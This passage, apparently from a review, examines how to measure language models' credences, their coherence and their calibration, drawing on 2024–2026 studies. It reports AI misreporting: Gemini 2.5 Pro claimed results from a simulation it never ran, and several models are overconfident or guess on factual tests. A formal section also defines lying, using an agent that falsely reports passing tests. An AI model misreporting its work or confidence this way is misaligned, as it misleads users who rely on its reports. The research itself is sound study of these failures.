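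Reports can be much steadier when the format stays the same. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models from two families to rate the same answers again using equivalent prompts. The ratings moved by only 0.04 to 0.08 on average, but 4% to 9% of them crossed a threshold of 0.8. For an agent that acts only above 0.8, the prompt's wording would therefore sometimes determine whether it acts.

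### How sampling settings change repeated answers

Counting answers avoids asking the model about itself, but the count depends on settings that the user chooses. Suppose there are only two possible answers, each one token long, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives "Fincher" a probability of 0.80. Dividing the scores by the temperature T has the effect of raising each probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling, so the expected share of "Fincher" is

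0.80^(1/T) / (0.80^(1/T) + 0.20^(1/T)).

| Temperature | Expected share of "Fincher" |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.67 |

Cutting off unlikely tokens can change the share even more. In top-p sampling, the software draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a limit p. With a limit of 0.75, "Fincher" is the only token in the set, so the model gives that answer every time. If the model has a credence, it is presumably encoded in the weights, which neither setting changes.

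Keeling and Street propose fixing this by sampling at a temperature of 1 without any cut-off. Developers typically use this temperature in training, so the resulting probabilities are the ones that training adjusted. Some studies use lower temperatures. Ghosh and colleagues drew ten answers per question at 0.8, and Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, drew sixteen at 0.5. In the two-answer example, these temperatures raise a probability of 0.80 to 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. Small samples add further error. With ten answers at a temperature of 1, the more likely answer's share would typically differ from 0.80 by about 0.13.

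The repair removes the distortion, but Keeling and Street point out that we still lack a mechanism that would make the spread of answers reflect a credence. Reading a credence from that spread relies on what Matta and colleagues call "sampling faithfulness", the assumption that the probability of generating an answer equals the model's credence that the answer is correct. But the answers vary because software draws tokens at random, whereas a credence expresses uncertainty about the world.

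There is also reason to expect that how often an agent gives an answer won't match its credence in that answer. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.80 in "Fincher" and 0.20 in "Coppola", and aims to answer correctly. If it always answers "Fincher", its probability of being right is 0.80 by its own estimate. If it answers "Fincher" 80% of the time and "Coppola" 20% of the time, that probability falls to 0.80² + 0.20² = 0.68. A rational agent would therefore always answer "Fincher", and researchers who counted its answers would infer a credence of 1 instead of 0.80.

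Learning to predict text may lead a model to spread its answers across several options, but later training that rewards correct answers favours always giving the best one. The share of "Fincher" answers could then rise from 0.80 towards 1, even at the recommended settings, without any change in the model's credence.

### Three bridge principles

When an answer is one token long, the share of many samples at a temperature of 1 that give that answer is approximately the token's probability, so researchers can save time by reading the probability directly. But a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, not a token, so researchers need a rule to connect it to a token probability. Keeling and Street call such a rule a bridge principle, and they examine three.

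Let X be the proposition, cr(X) the model's credence in it, and P(t) the probability of token t after a prompt that asks whether X is true. Let A be the set of tokens that mean "yes" and D the set that mean "no".

- Simple: cr(X) = P(Yes)
- Additive: cr(X) = Σ_{t in A} P(t)
- Normalised: cr(X) = Σ_{t in A} P(t) / (Σ_{t in A} P(t) + Σ_{t in D} P(t))

Suppose the prompt is "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and the model gives the following probabilities.

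| Next token | Yes | yes | sure | No | probably | other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The simple principle gives a credence of 0.55. It leaves out "yes" and "sure", although they mean the same as "Yes" here. The additive principle includes their probabilities and gives 0.70. But adding up the probabilities of the tokens for "no" gives a credence of only 0.15 that Fincher did not direct the film, so the two credences sum to 0.85 when they should sum to 1. The remaining 0.15 belongs to "probably" and to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". The normalised principle leaves these tokens out and gives 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82.

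Leaving out "triangle" is reasonable because it expresses no view about Fincher, but "probably" does express one, and excluding it can give absurd results. Suppose a model gives "probably" a probability of 0.96 and "Yes" 0.04. The normalised principle assigns the model a credence of 1, although the model will nearly always answer "probably".

Counting "probably" as "yes" raises the result in the original example to 0.82/0.97, or 0.85, but treats a hedged answer as a full one. The 0.12 is the probability that the word "probably" appears, while the word's meaning indicates how sure a speaker is. We could weight each word by the credence it expresses, for example 1 for "Yes", 0.7 for "probably" and 0 for "No", which gives 0.81. But the 0.7 is arbitrary, and people often say "yes" without being certain. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of a word with the confidence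 it expresses.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, defend a version of the normalised principle, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. It counts whole phrases, such as "I couldn't agree more", as well as single tokens. They exclude expressions of certainty and doubt because, if saying "I am certain" helped determine a model's credence, we could not independently ask whether a model that says it has a high credence. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", where only "p" counts as assent.

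This works for "I am quite sure", but "probably p" does not assert p, and someone who says it may be unwilling to do so. Researchers can avoid hedged answers by telling the model to answer only yes or no, but Hofweber and colleagues note that this changes the text the model is continuing. As a practical approximation, they suggest leaving the prompt alone and comparing only the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No". In the example, that gives 0.55/0.70, or 0.79. They also restrict their definition to beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, so the definition does not apply to a model that lies.

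### The same question in other words

Even with a perfect rule for interpreting "probably", the wording of the question would still matter. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" ask about the same proposition, but a model can give different probabilities of "Yes" after each. Anyone who proposes a bridge principle based on one wording needs a reason for preferring it to the other.

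To measure how much wording affects repeated answers, Matta and colleagues repeatedly asked a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion weights about 1,500 facts, using two wordings for each. The share of the most common answer differed between wordings by 0.163 on average. Chance accounts for part of this. If an answer had a probability of 0.80 under both wordings, its share in two sets of sixteen answers would still differ by about 0.11 on average. But in tests on six models, the differences grew when the researchers increased the sample from 4 answers to 16, whereas differences due to chance should shrink. The Qwen model's reported confidence changed by only 0.025 between wordings, but mainly because it nearly always reported being close to certain.

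Researchers could average over many wordings. Keeling and Street reply that this more complex method would need its own justification. Researchers would have to decide which wordings to include and how to weight them, and they would still need a reason to think the average is a credence.

### Semantic entropy

Engineers who want to catch a model's mistakes can deal with synonyms without first settling what a credence is. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, look for confabulations, by which they mean wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Their method has three steps:

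1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller model trained for this task.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers spread over different meanings.

In the version that needs only the answers, which *HalluScan* (2026) also sets out, p_k is the share of answers in group k, and the semantic entropy is

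H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times. It says "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "France's capital Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. Treating each wording as a different answer gives an entropy of 1.28, using natural logarithms. Grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for Lyon, and an entropy of 0.33. If all ten answers meant Paris, the entropy over meanings would be 0.

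Another version weights the answers by their token probabilities, but *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) warns that these probabilities can be highly sensitive to small changes in the model. The grouping can also fail. Asked when a broadcaster launched its digital service, one model answered sometimes "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Similarly, "Probably Paris" does not imply "Paris", so a strict judge would put it in its own group, and we would again have to decide how it should affect the credence in Paris.

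Semantic entropy describes the answers to a question as a whole, so it is not itself a credence. It would also be 0.33 if the model had said "Lyon" nine times and "Paris" once. The share of answers in a group is a better candidate, but it still depends on temperature and wording. Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that their method detects mistakes a model makes consistently. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, every additional sample agreed with the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. This limits the method as an error detector but does not count against it as a measure of credence, since a model could be very confident of something false.

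### Where each method takes its reading

Researchers can also look for uncertainty before the model produces any text. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by the stage of the computation they measure. Parts of the network produce updates that add up to the activations. The activations determine the token probabilities, which determine how likely the model is to express each meaning.

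| Method | What it reads | What else it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations | Examples to train the probe |
| Probability of "True" or "Yes" | Token probabilities | Usually nothing |
| Repeated answers, semantic entropy | Meanings of sampled answers | Many samples and a judge of which answers mean the same |
| Reported confidence | The model's own statement | Usually nothing |

Each stage can lose information from the one before. For example, multiplying all the final activations by the same positive number leaves the token probabilities unchanged, because the network rescales the activations before computing the probabilities. If two internal states with different credences led to the same token probabilities, no method that uses only the output could distinguish them. Liang and colleagues describe a very small model that gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question in every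 sample, although its activations lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

In their tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, losing this information usually made little difference to how well they could predict whether an answer was correct. However, they define uncertainty as the spread of the model's predictions, and a system without beliefs could also have such a spread. Their results show where information about correctness is available, but they don't locate a credence.

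Another problem with probes is that they may detect a property of the question rather than the model's assessment of what it knows. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single run, which avoids repeated sampling. Ghosh and colleagues trained similar probes to predict, before a model answered, whether its answers would vary. On factual questions, the probes usually succeeded within the first few layers. But in 9 of 11 cases, at the first layer where the probe succeeded, it did no better than a simple program that saw only the words of the question. Some kinds of question may produce more varied answers, and a probe can learn to recognise those kinds.

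### Absent credences or poor measurements

Keeling and Street's objections concern measurement, and most would apply even to a model with definite credences. Changing the temperature changes the model's answers but not its weights, so it is no reason to doubt that the weights encode a credence. The problem with "probably" shows that a formula for calculating credences from tokens fails, but it does not affect behaviourists, who would construct credences from choices.

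The objections weaken the case for credences indirectly. Until researchers have reason to think that a method measures credences, they cannot cite its results as evidence that models have them. Agreement between independent methods would help, but Ghosh and colleagues found little in the small models they tested. Reported confidence correlated at only 0.09 with the other measures. Repeated answers and probes agreed moderately well, but this is weak evidence of credences because the researchers had trained the probes to predict how much the answers would vary.

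Sensitivity to wording is the most serious challenge to the claim that models have credences. A credence in a proposition should not change when only the wording of the question does. Matta and colleagues point out that when measurements do not fit any single set of probabilities, either the model's credences are incoherent or the measurements fail to reflect them. Researchers could look for evidence of which is true by probing the model's activations after each wording. If a well-tested probe gave the same reading each time while the answers changed, the problem would probably be in how the model turns its credence into an answer. If the reading changed too, the model might have no single credence in the proposition.

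Such a model could still have a less precise state of belief. If different wordings of the question give values from 0.66 to 0.82, we can represent the model's state by a set of probability functions, like the set for the ancient coin in the first section. On a threshold view, the model would believe the proposition if the threshold were 0.6 but not if it were 0.9, and at 0.75 there would be no definite answer. We could still say that the model considers this proposition more likely than one whose values run from 0.05 to 0.20.

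Ascribing credences would be of little use if the ranges for most propositions covered nearly the whole scale. Smolin and Wilder found that one number per case predicts many of a strong model's answers, which suggests that the ranges are narrower, at least for the kinds of case they tested.

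## Whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent with one another

If an agent says it is 70% sure the tests passed and 60% sure they failed, the two numbers cannot both be credences of a coherent agent, because they should add up to 100%. Researchers can detect such a conflict without deciding how to measure a credence or finding out whether the tests passed. Herrmann and Levinstein look for coherence in a model's internal representations, but the same requirement applies to the numbers a model states.

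### A guaranteed loss

Suppose an agent forecasts when a release will go out. It gives a probability of 0.30 to Monday, 0.30 to Tuesday and 0.50 to "Monday or Tuesday". The release cannot go out on both days, so the last probability should be the sum of the first two, 0.60.

We can treat each probability as the price at which the agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. An opponent sells the agent a ticket on A and a ticket on B for $0.30 each, and buys a ticket on "A or B" from the agent for $0.50. The table shows the agent's gains and losses in dollars.

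| Release goes out on | Ticket on A | Ticket on B | Ticket sold on "A or B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.70 | −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Tuesday | −0.30 | +0.70 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Another day | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.50 | −0.10 |

The agent loses $0.10 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite set of betting prices allows no Dutch book, meaning a combination of bets that loses money in every possible outcome, if and only if some probability function gives exactly those prices. If the prices come from a probability function, every bet has an expected profit of zero under that function, and so does every combination of bets. A combination with an expected profit of zero cannot lose money in every outcome. Conversely, if no probability function gives the prices, a Dutch book exists. Andrews (2026)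 points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a model whose stated probabilities allow no Dutch book cannot fail any other test of coherence on the same answers.

### Forecasts about share prices

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used the theorem to measure how incoherent a model's forecasts are. They calculated the largest profit that an opponent could guarantee per unit staked:

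L = max_b min_ω Σ_i b_i (1_i(ω) − p_i), where Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1

Here p_i is the stated probability of event i, and b_i is the opponent's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. The term 1_i(ω) is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 otherwise. Linear programming, a standard technique, finds the best stakes.

In the release example, the opponent makes three bets of equal size, so L is 0.10/3, or about 0.033. L also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent. If the agent lowered its forecasts for A and B to 0.267 and raised "A or B" to 0.533, the first two would sum to the third, and no forecast would change by more than about 0.033.

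Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models a share's returns on the previous 60 trading days, divided by their standard deviation, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. The boundaries −1, 0 and 1 make four basic ranges, which can be combined into 14 questions. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user. One model gave 0.40 to the range from −1 to 0 and 0.38 to the range from 0 to 1, but 0.82 to the two ranges together, when the sum is 0.78.

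Over 100 combinations of share and date, the average guaranteed profit ran from 0.002 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts could be made coherent by changing each number by at most about 0.2 percentage points, while Mistral's needed changes of up to about 20 points. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but a forecaster can be coherent and badly wrong, for example by being certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%.

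Questions with more logical links produced more incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two shares and added 16 questions about both together, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024, which is more than the average profit in the original test. Extra questions can only increase this measure, because they give the opponent more bets to choose from, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight questions. In some sets, four of the answers had to add up to a fifth. Other sets used the same kinds of question without this connection. The profit was about 0.001 higher for the connected sets when the questions covered two shares, and 0.002 higher when they covered two days.

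Irrelevant remarks in the prompt had a larger effect, increasing incoherence up to tenfold. They included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%. A user's uninformed hunch that the probability was around 70% was among the most disruptive. Anchoring could explain this. If the hunch pulls every answer a tenth of the way towards 70%, a forecast of 0.30 becomes 0.34, while the forecast of 0.70 for the opposite event stays the same, so the two add up to 1.04.

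Random sampling explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions.

### Calibration without coherence

The program in the first section that attached "I am 75% sure" to every answer was perfectly calibrated. But if it answers "Fincher" in some runs and "Coppola" in others when asked who directed *Fight Club*, it assigns a probability of 75% to each of two incompatible answers. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) presents CoherenceBench, a set of tests for such conflicts, because standard calibration tests miss them.

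Matta and colleagues asked a Qwen reasoning model each question 16 times, and it reported near-certainty in almost every answer. When they added up its confidence in the different answers to each question, the total differed from 1 by about 5 on average. Six different answers at 99% each would give a difference of 4.94. Confidence values this far from summing to 1 cannot be credences, or even close to them.

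Another of Matta and colleagues' results is less convincing. They asked two-step questions, like "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?", and then asked the second step alone, naming the director. They measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed. In 31% of cases, confidence was lower on the second version, although it seems easier. They count this as incoherent, but a coherent agent can lose confidence in this way. Suppose it is 90% sure that Sofia Coppola directed the film and certain that she was born in New York, so it is at least 90% sure that the answer is New York. If it then learns that the director was David Fincher, it may have little idea where he was born. The comparison shows incoherence only when the agent already had the right director in mind.

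The evidence that calibration and coherence diverge in practice is also mixed. Training a Llama model on human feedback improved its calibration slightly but made its confidence in two-step answers 15% less consistent with its confidence in the steps. Telling another Llama model to think step by step improved both calibration and consistency. Penalising a model for every Dutch book it allowed made it more coherent than training it to match known outcomes did. A model trained with this penalty may have learned to state consistent probabilities without having credences that they express.

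The amount of incoherence also depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text, and separately whether it did not apply. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.29 when the researchers used token probabilities, but by only 0.12 when the model stated its probabilities. In 196 of 480 pairs, "no" had a higher token probability than "yes" for both questions. The model may therefore have more coherent credences than its token probabilities suggest.

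### Changing a credence in response to evidence

A coherent agent must also change its credences by conditionalization, the norm for updating from the first section. Bayes's rule turns this into a formula for the credence in a hypothesis H after learning evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / (P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | ¬H) P(¬H))

Agent B's P(H) is 0.80, and its credences imply that the status badge is green with probability 0.9 if the tests passed and 0.2 if they failed. The rule gives 0.72/(0.72 + 0.04), the same 0.95 as before.

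Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 767 patient records from a diabetes dataset. For each patient, they followed these steps:

1. They gave the model a random selection of the patient's measurements and took its token probability for a diagnosis of diabetes as its initial credence.
2. They obtained the model's estimates of how likely the remaining measurements were if the patient had diabetes, and if not. From these they calculated the new credence that Bayes's rule required.
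3. They revealed the remaining measurements and took the model's new token probability.

The average gap between the new probability and the required one was as large as 30 percentage points. The mean squared difference was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. A value of 0.25 corresponds to a root-mean-square gap of 50 points, which is larger than the average gap because squaring gives more weight to large gaps. For every model except GPT-4o, the new probability predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the initial one, even though the model had received more information.

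These gaps may overstate the models' incoherence. Estimating how likely a particular set of measurements is among diabetic patients is much harder than giving a diagnosis, and an error in that estimate changes the answer counted as correct. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that poor methods of measuring confidence may cause some of the inconsistencies. Their prompt also required a single-letter answer, so the models could not reason first.

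Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that reasoning makes a large difference to consistency. They invented proteins, told models how each protein's properties were distributed, and asked which protein an experiment had probably measured. In one case, the correct probability for one protein under Bayes's rule was 0.967. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 without reasoning and exactly 0.967 with it. In a harder case with no simple formula for the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without access to code, reported the results of a simulation it had not run and gave 0.847 to a protein whose probability was about 0.26. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and gave 0.266.

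The protein test shows whether a model can apply Bayes's rule, not whether it has credences of its own, because the prompt supplied every number the calculation needed. Filbry and colleagues also used 20 questions, in which a model had to work out which animal fitted the answers so far. They calculated the correct update from the model's own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method with four fixed hypotheses. The models' probabilities soon departed from what their own estimates implied when they answered without reasoning, but Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions when it used reasoning.

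Even among models that have had only the first phase of training, and no later training in reasoning, larger and more capable ones follow Bayes's rule more closely, according to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025).

### People are incoherent too

People also break the laws of probability, but we do not conclude that they have no beliefs. Many people judge "A and B" to be more probable than A alone, which is called the conjunction fallacy. When three or more possibilities cover every case, people's probabilities for them tend to add up to more than 1. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models deviate from the laws of probability in similar, systematic ways. Li and colleagues found that when three labels covered every case, the probabilities given by Jev, a commercial model designed to output probabilities, added up to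 1.14 on average. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) allows that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that do not form a consistent set of probabilities.

The comparison with people defeats the argument that models have no beliefs because their numbers are incoherent, but it gives no reason to think that models do have beliefs. We have plenty of other evidence that people have beliefs, and a model trained on people's writing could reproduce their mistakes by imitation. The comparison also defends the idea that models have plain beliefs better than the idea that they have exact credences, since many philosophers doubt that even people have exact credences.

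We can judge how much incoherence is tolerable from L, which measures how far the stated numbers are from a coherent set. If L is 0.002, we can read "90% sure" as a credence of about 0.90, because we can make the model's answers coherent without changing any of them by more than 0.2 percentage points. If L is 0.20, the nearest coherent set might give the same statement a credence of 0.70. We may then be able to say only that the agent finds one claim much more likely than another, as when rewording a question produces a range of answers. Further questions can raise L but not lower it, so a low value on a few questions is weak evidence of coherence in general.

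Some conflicts are damaging even to this modest reading. Filbry and colleagues put related questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro in separate conversations and obtained these forecasts:

| Rule it broke | Forecast | Conflicting forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation add up to 1 | A Democrat will win the 2028 US presidential election: 50% | Someone who is not a Democrat will win: 55% |
| A stronger claim is not more probable | Russia will control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026: 60% | It will control at least 75%: 80% |
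| The same event has the same probability | At least 1,000 people will die in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll will reach four figures: 10% |

The election forecasts would be consistent if each changed by only 2.5 points, so they fit a credence of roughly one half. The Donbas forecasts are worse. Controlling 75% of a region implies controlling 70% of it, but the model gave the 75% claim the higher probability, so we cannot even say which claim it finds more likely.

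### The model or the conversation

When Filbry and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, the three models they tested broke these rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions one after another in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The study counts even tiny deviations as violations, and some of its supposedly equivalent questions are not equivalent. For example, a share price can dip below $100 during the day without closing below it. These problems affect both settings, so they do not explain the difference. Andrews and Sarkar found the same pattern with GPT-OSS-120B, whose incoherence almost disappeared when they asked all 14 questions in one request.

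Filbry and colleagues suggest that separate conversations share no lasting representation. We might therefore treat each conversation as a separate believer, as Chalmers does with quasi-beliefs. Giving a Democrat 50% in one conversation and the other candidates 55% in another would then be like a disagreement between two people. Andrews says it is similarly not clear that a model's probabilities should agree when it plays different characters, so he recommends testing coherence within one role. But a change of role does not explain the conflicts here, because the prompts always cast the model as a forecaster.

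Treating conversations as separate believers also makes coherence too easy, since a conversation with only one question has no other answer to conflict with. The conversations in these tests were identical until the question arrived, with the same 60 returns in GPT-OSS-120B's context each time. If a conversation has credences at that point, they should determine how the model would answer each possible question, and separate sessions show those answers. If the model would answer 50% to one question and 55% to its opposite, the conversation is already incoherent before anyone asks either. It becomes coherent once the first answer is in the context, because the model can then subtract that answer from 100%.

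Consistent answers in a conversation do not guarantee that the model's internal state stays fixed. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that must secretly choose an object in a game of 20 questions. Its internal state can shift from one object to another while all its answers remain consistent.

Coherent credences are therefore most plausible within a conversation in which the model has already considered how the propositions are related. We can usually ascribe only a range of probabilities to the model as a whole. This matters when an agent divides a task among several sessions. Suppose one session estimates that the tests passed with probability 0.9, and another estimates that the release will work with probability 0.8 if they passed. Multiplying these gives 0.72, but nothing ensures that either session would give that number if asked for the probability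 that the tests passed and the release will work. Filbry and colleagues recommend that agents record their probabilities and carry the record from one conversation to the next, which would let later sessions consider earlier estimates.

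## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy and internal uncertainty

An agent can state probabilities that obey every law of probability and still be wrong about the world, or give numbers that have little to do with how uncertain it is. There are three further standards for a statement like "I am 90% sure that the tests passed":

- Calibration: about 90% of the claims the agent makes at this level are true.
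- Faithfulness: the number matches the agent's own internal uncertainty, whether or not the agent is right.
- Sincerity: the agent believes what it says.

An agent's stated confidence can match its internal uncertainty but not its accuracy, or the reverse. Suppose a model names Sofia Coppola as the director of *Fight Club* in all 20 samples and says each time that it is certain. If consistency across samples measures its internal uncertainty, the statement is faithful, but a model that is equally certain of many such errors is badly calibrated. A model could also be calibrated because it imitates a calibrated person, even if the confidence it states reflects nothing about its own state.

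### Sincerity in the logic of belief

Logicians have used the belief operator to define several ways of being insincere. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviews definitions that add two operators. C_ij p means that i communicates p to j, and I_i p means that i intends to make p true. (C does not mean common knowledge here, and I does not mean implicit knowledge.)

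| Kind of statement | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | C_ij p ∧ B_i ¬p ∧ I_i B_j p | i tells j that p, believes p is false, and intends j to believe p |
| "Talking through one's hat" | C_ij p ∧ ¬B_i p | i tells j that p without believing it |
| Bullshit | C_i p ∧ ¬B_i p ∧ ¬B_i ¬p | i says that p, but believes neither p nor its negation |

The definition of a lie comes from Chiaki Sakama and colleagues (2010), and Heidenreich considers it the best of those he reviews. Under this definition, a lie can be a true statement. An agent that believes the tests failed but reports that they passed, to convince the user, is lying even if they did pass. Barry O'Neill (2003) defined talking through one's hat, which includes every lie by an agent with consistent beliefs, because such an agent does not believe p if it believes ¬p. Martin Caminada (2009) gave the formula for bullshit, a concept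 he took from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. We can call a statement of p sincere when B_i p is true.

To apply this to stated confidence, let p be "my credence that the tests passed is 0.9". In van Eijck and Renne's logic, agents know their own credences, so an agent that says p is sincere exactly when its credence is 0.9, and sincerity coincides with faithfulness. The two can differ if an agent can be wrong about its own credence. For example, an agent with a credence of 0.6 that believes its credence is 0.9 is sincere but not faithful when it says "I am 90% sure". If a model has no belief about its credence, the same statement fits Caminada's formula for bullshit. Testing for sincerity would require identifying a model's beliefs about its own confidence, so most experiments measure calibration or faithfulness instead.

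### Measuring calibration and discrimination

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, uses each answer separately:

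Brier score = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

In this formula, p_i is the confidence stated for answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure it with AUROC, as they do for probes. Here AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

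Suppose three models each get the same 70 of 100 questions right. The constant model gives a confidence of 70% on every question. The informative model gives 90% on 60 questions, where it gets 54 right, and 40% on the other 40, where it gets 16 right. The inflated model gives 100% on the same 60 questions and 80% on the other 40.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
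| Informative | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Inflated | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.79 |

The constant model has the same defect as the first section's program, which attached "75%" to every answer. None of the inflated model's numbers is accurate, but they help a user decide which answers to check, and a user who knew the model's record could read "80%" as 40%. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so the informative model scores better than the other two.

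### Results from 2022 to 2026

Early results were fairly encouraging. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found well-calibrated confidence signals in language models, and Stephanie Lin and colleagues introduced the method of having a model state its confidence in words. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues showed that, for models trained on human feedback, stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities. But the models were still overconfident when simply asked for a number. In 2024, Miao Xiong and colleagues found that miscalibration persisted across different ways of asking.

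Several 2026 studies found the same problem in newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. In one condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 or more. Its confidence in these averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Nearly all its answers fell in this range, while Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more widely.

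*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time, with an ECE of 0.069 and a Brier score of 0.103. A model with the same accuracy that always said "76%" would have a Brier score of 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.18, so Opus's stated confidence helps separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 55% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.367, worse than the 0.247 it would have scored by always stating its average accuracy. Users would have been better off without its individual confidence numbers. A human tester had the lowest ECE.

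Calibration also varies with the task. On problems about logical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and more for the other models. At the highest of five confidence levels, GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008, while Gemini's was 0.12. A user could therefore rely on GPT-5.2's top rating for these problems, but the result may not hold for medical questions. All the models in these three studies now have successors.

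Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that discrimination is the harder problem. In the studies they review, AUROC for factual questions mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85, whatever method produced the confidence score. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers too. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of them, and that share would fall below 5% only with an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

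### How often current models guess

For the newest models, the most widely available figures measure guessing instead of stated confidence. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual knowledge in which a model may decline to answer. The current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, has 3,000 questions. The testing firm calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

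wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Rates can change quickly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The firm removed easy questions from the test in October, so the 51% is not directly comparable with the newer figures.

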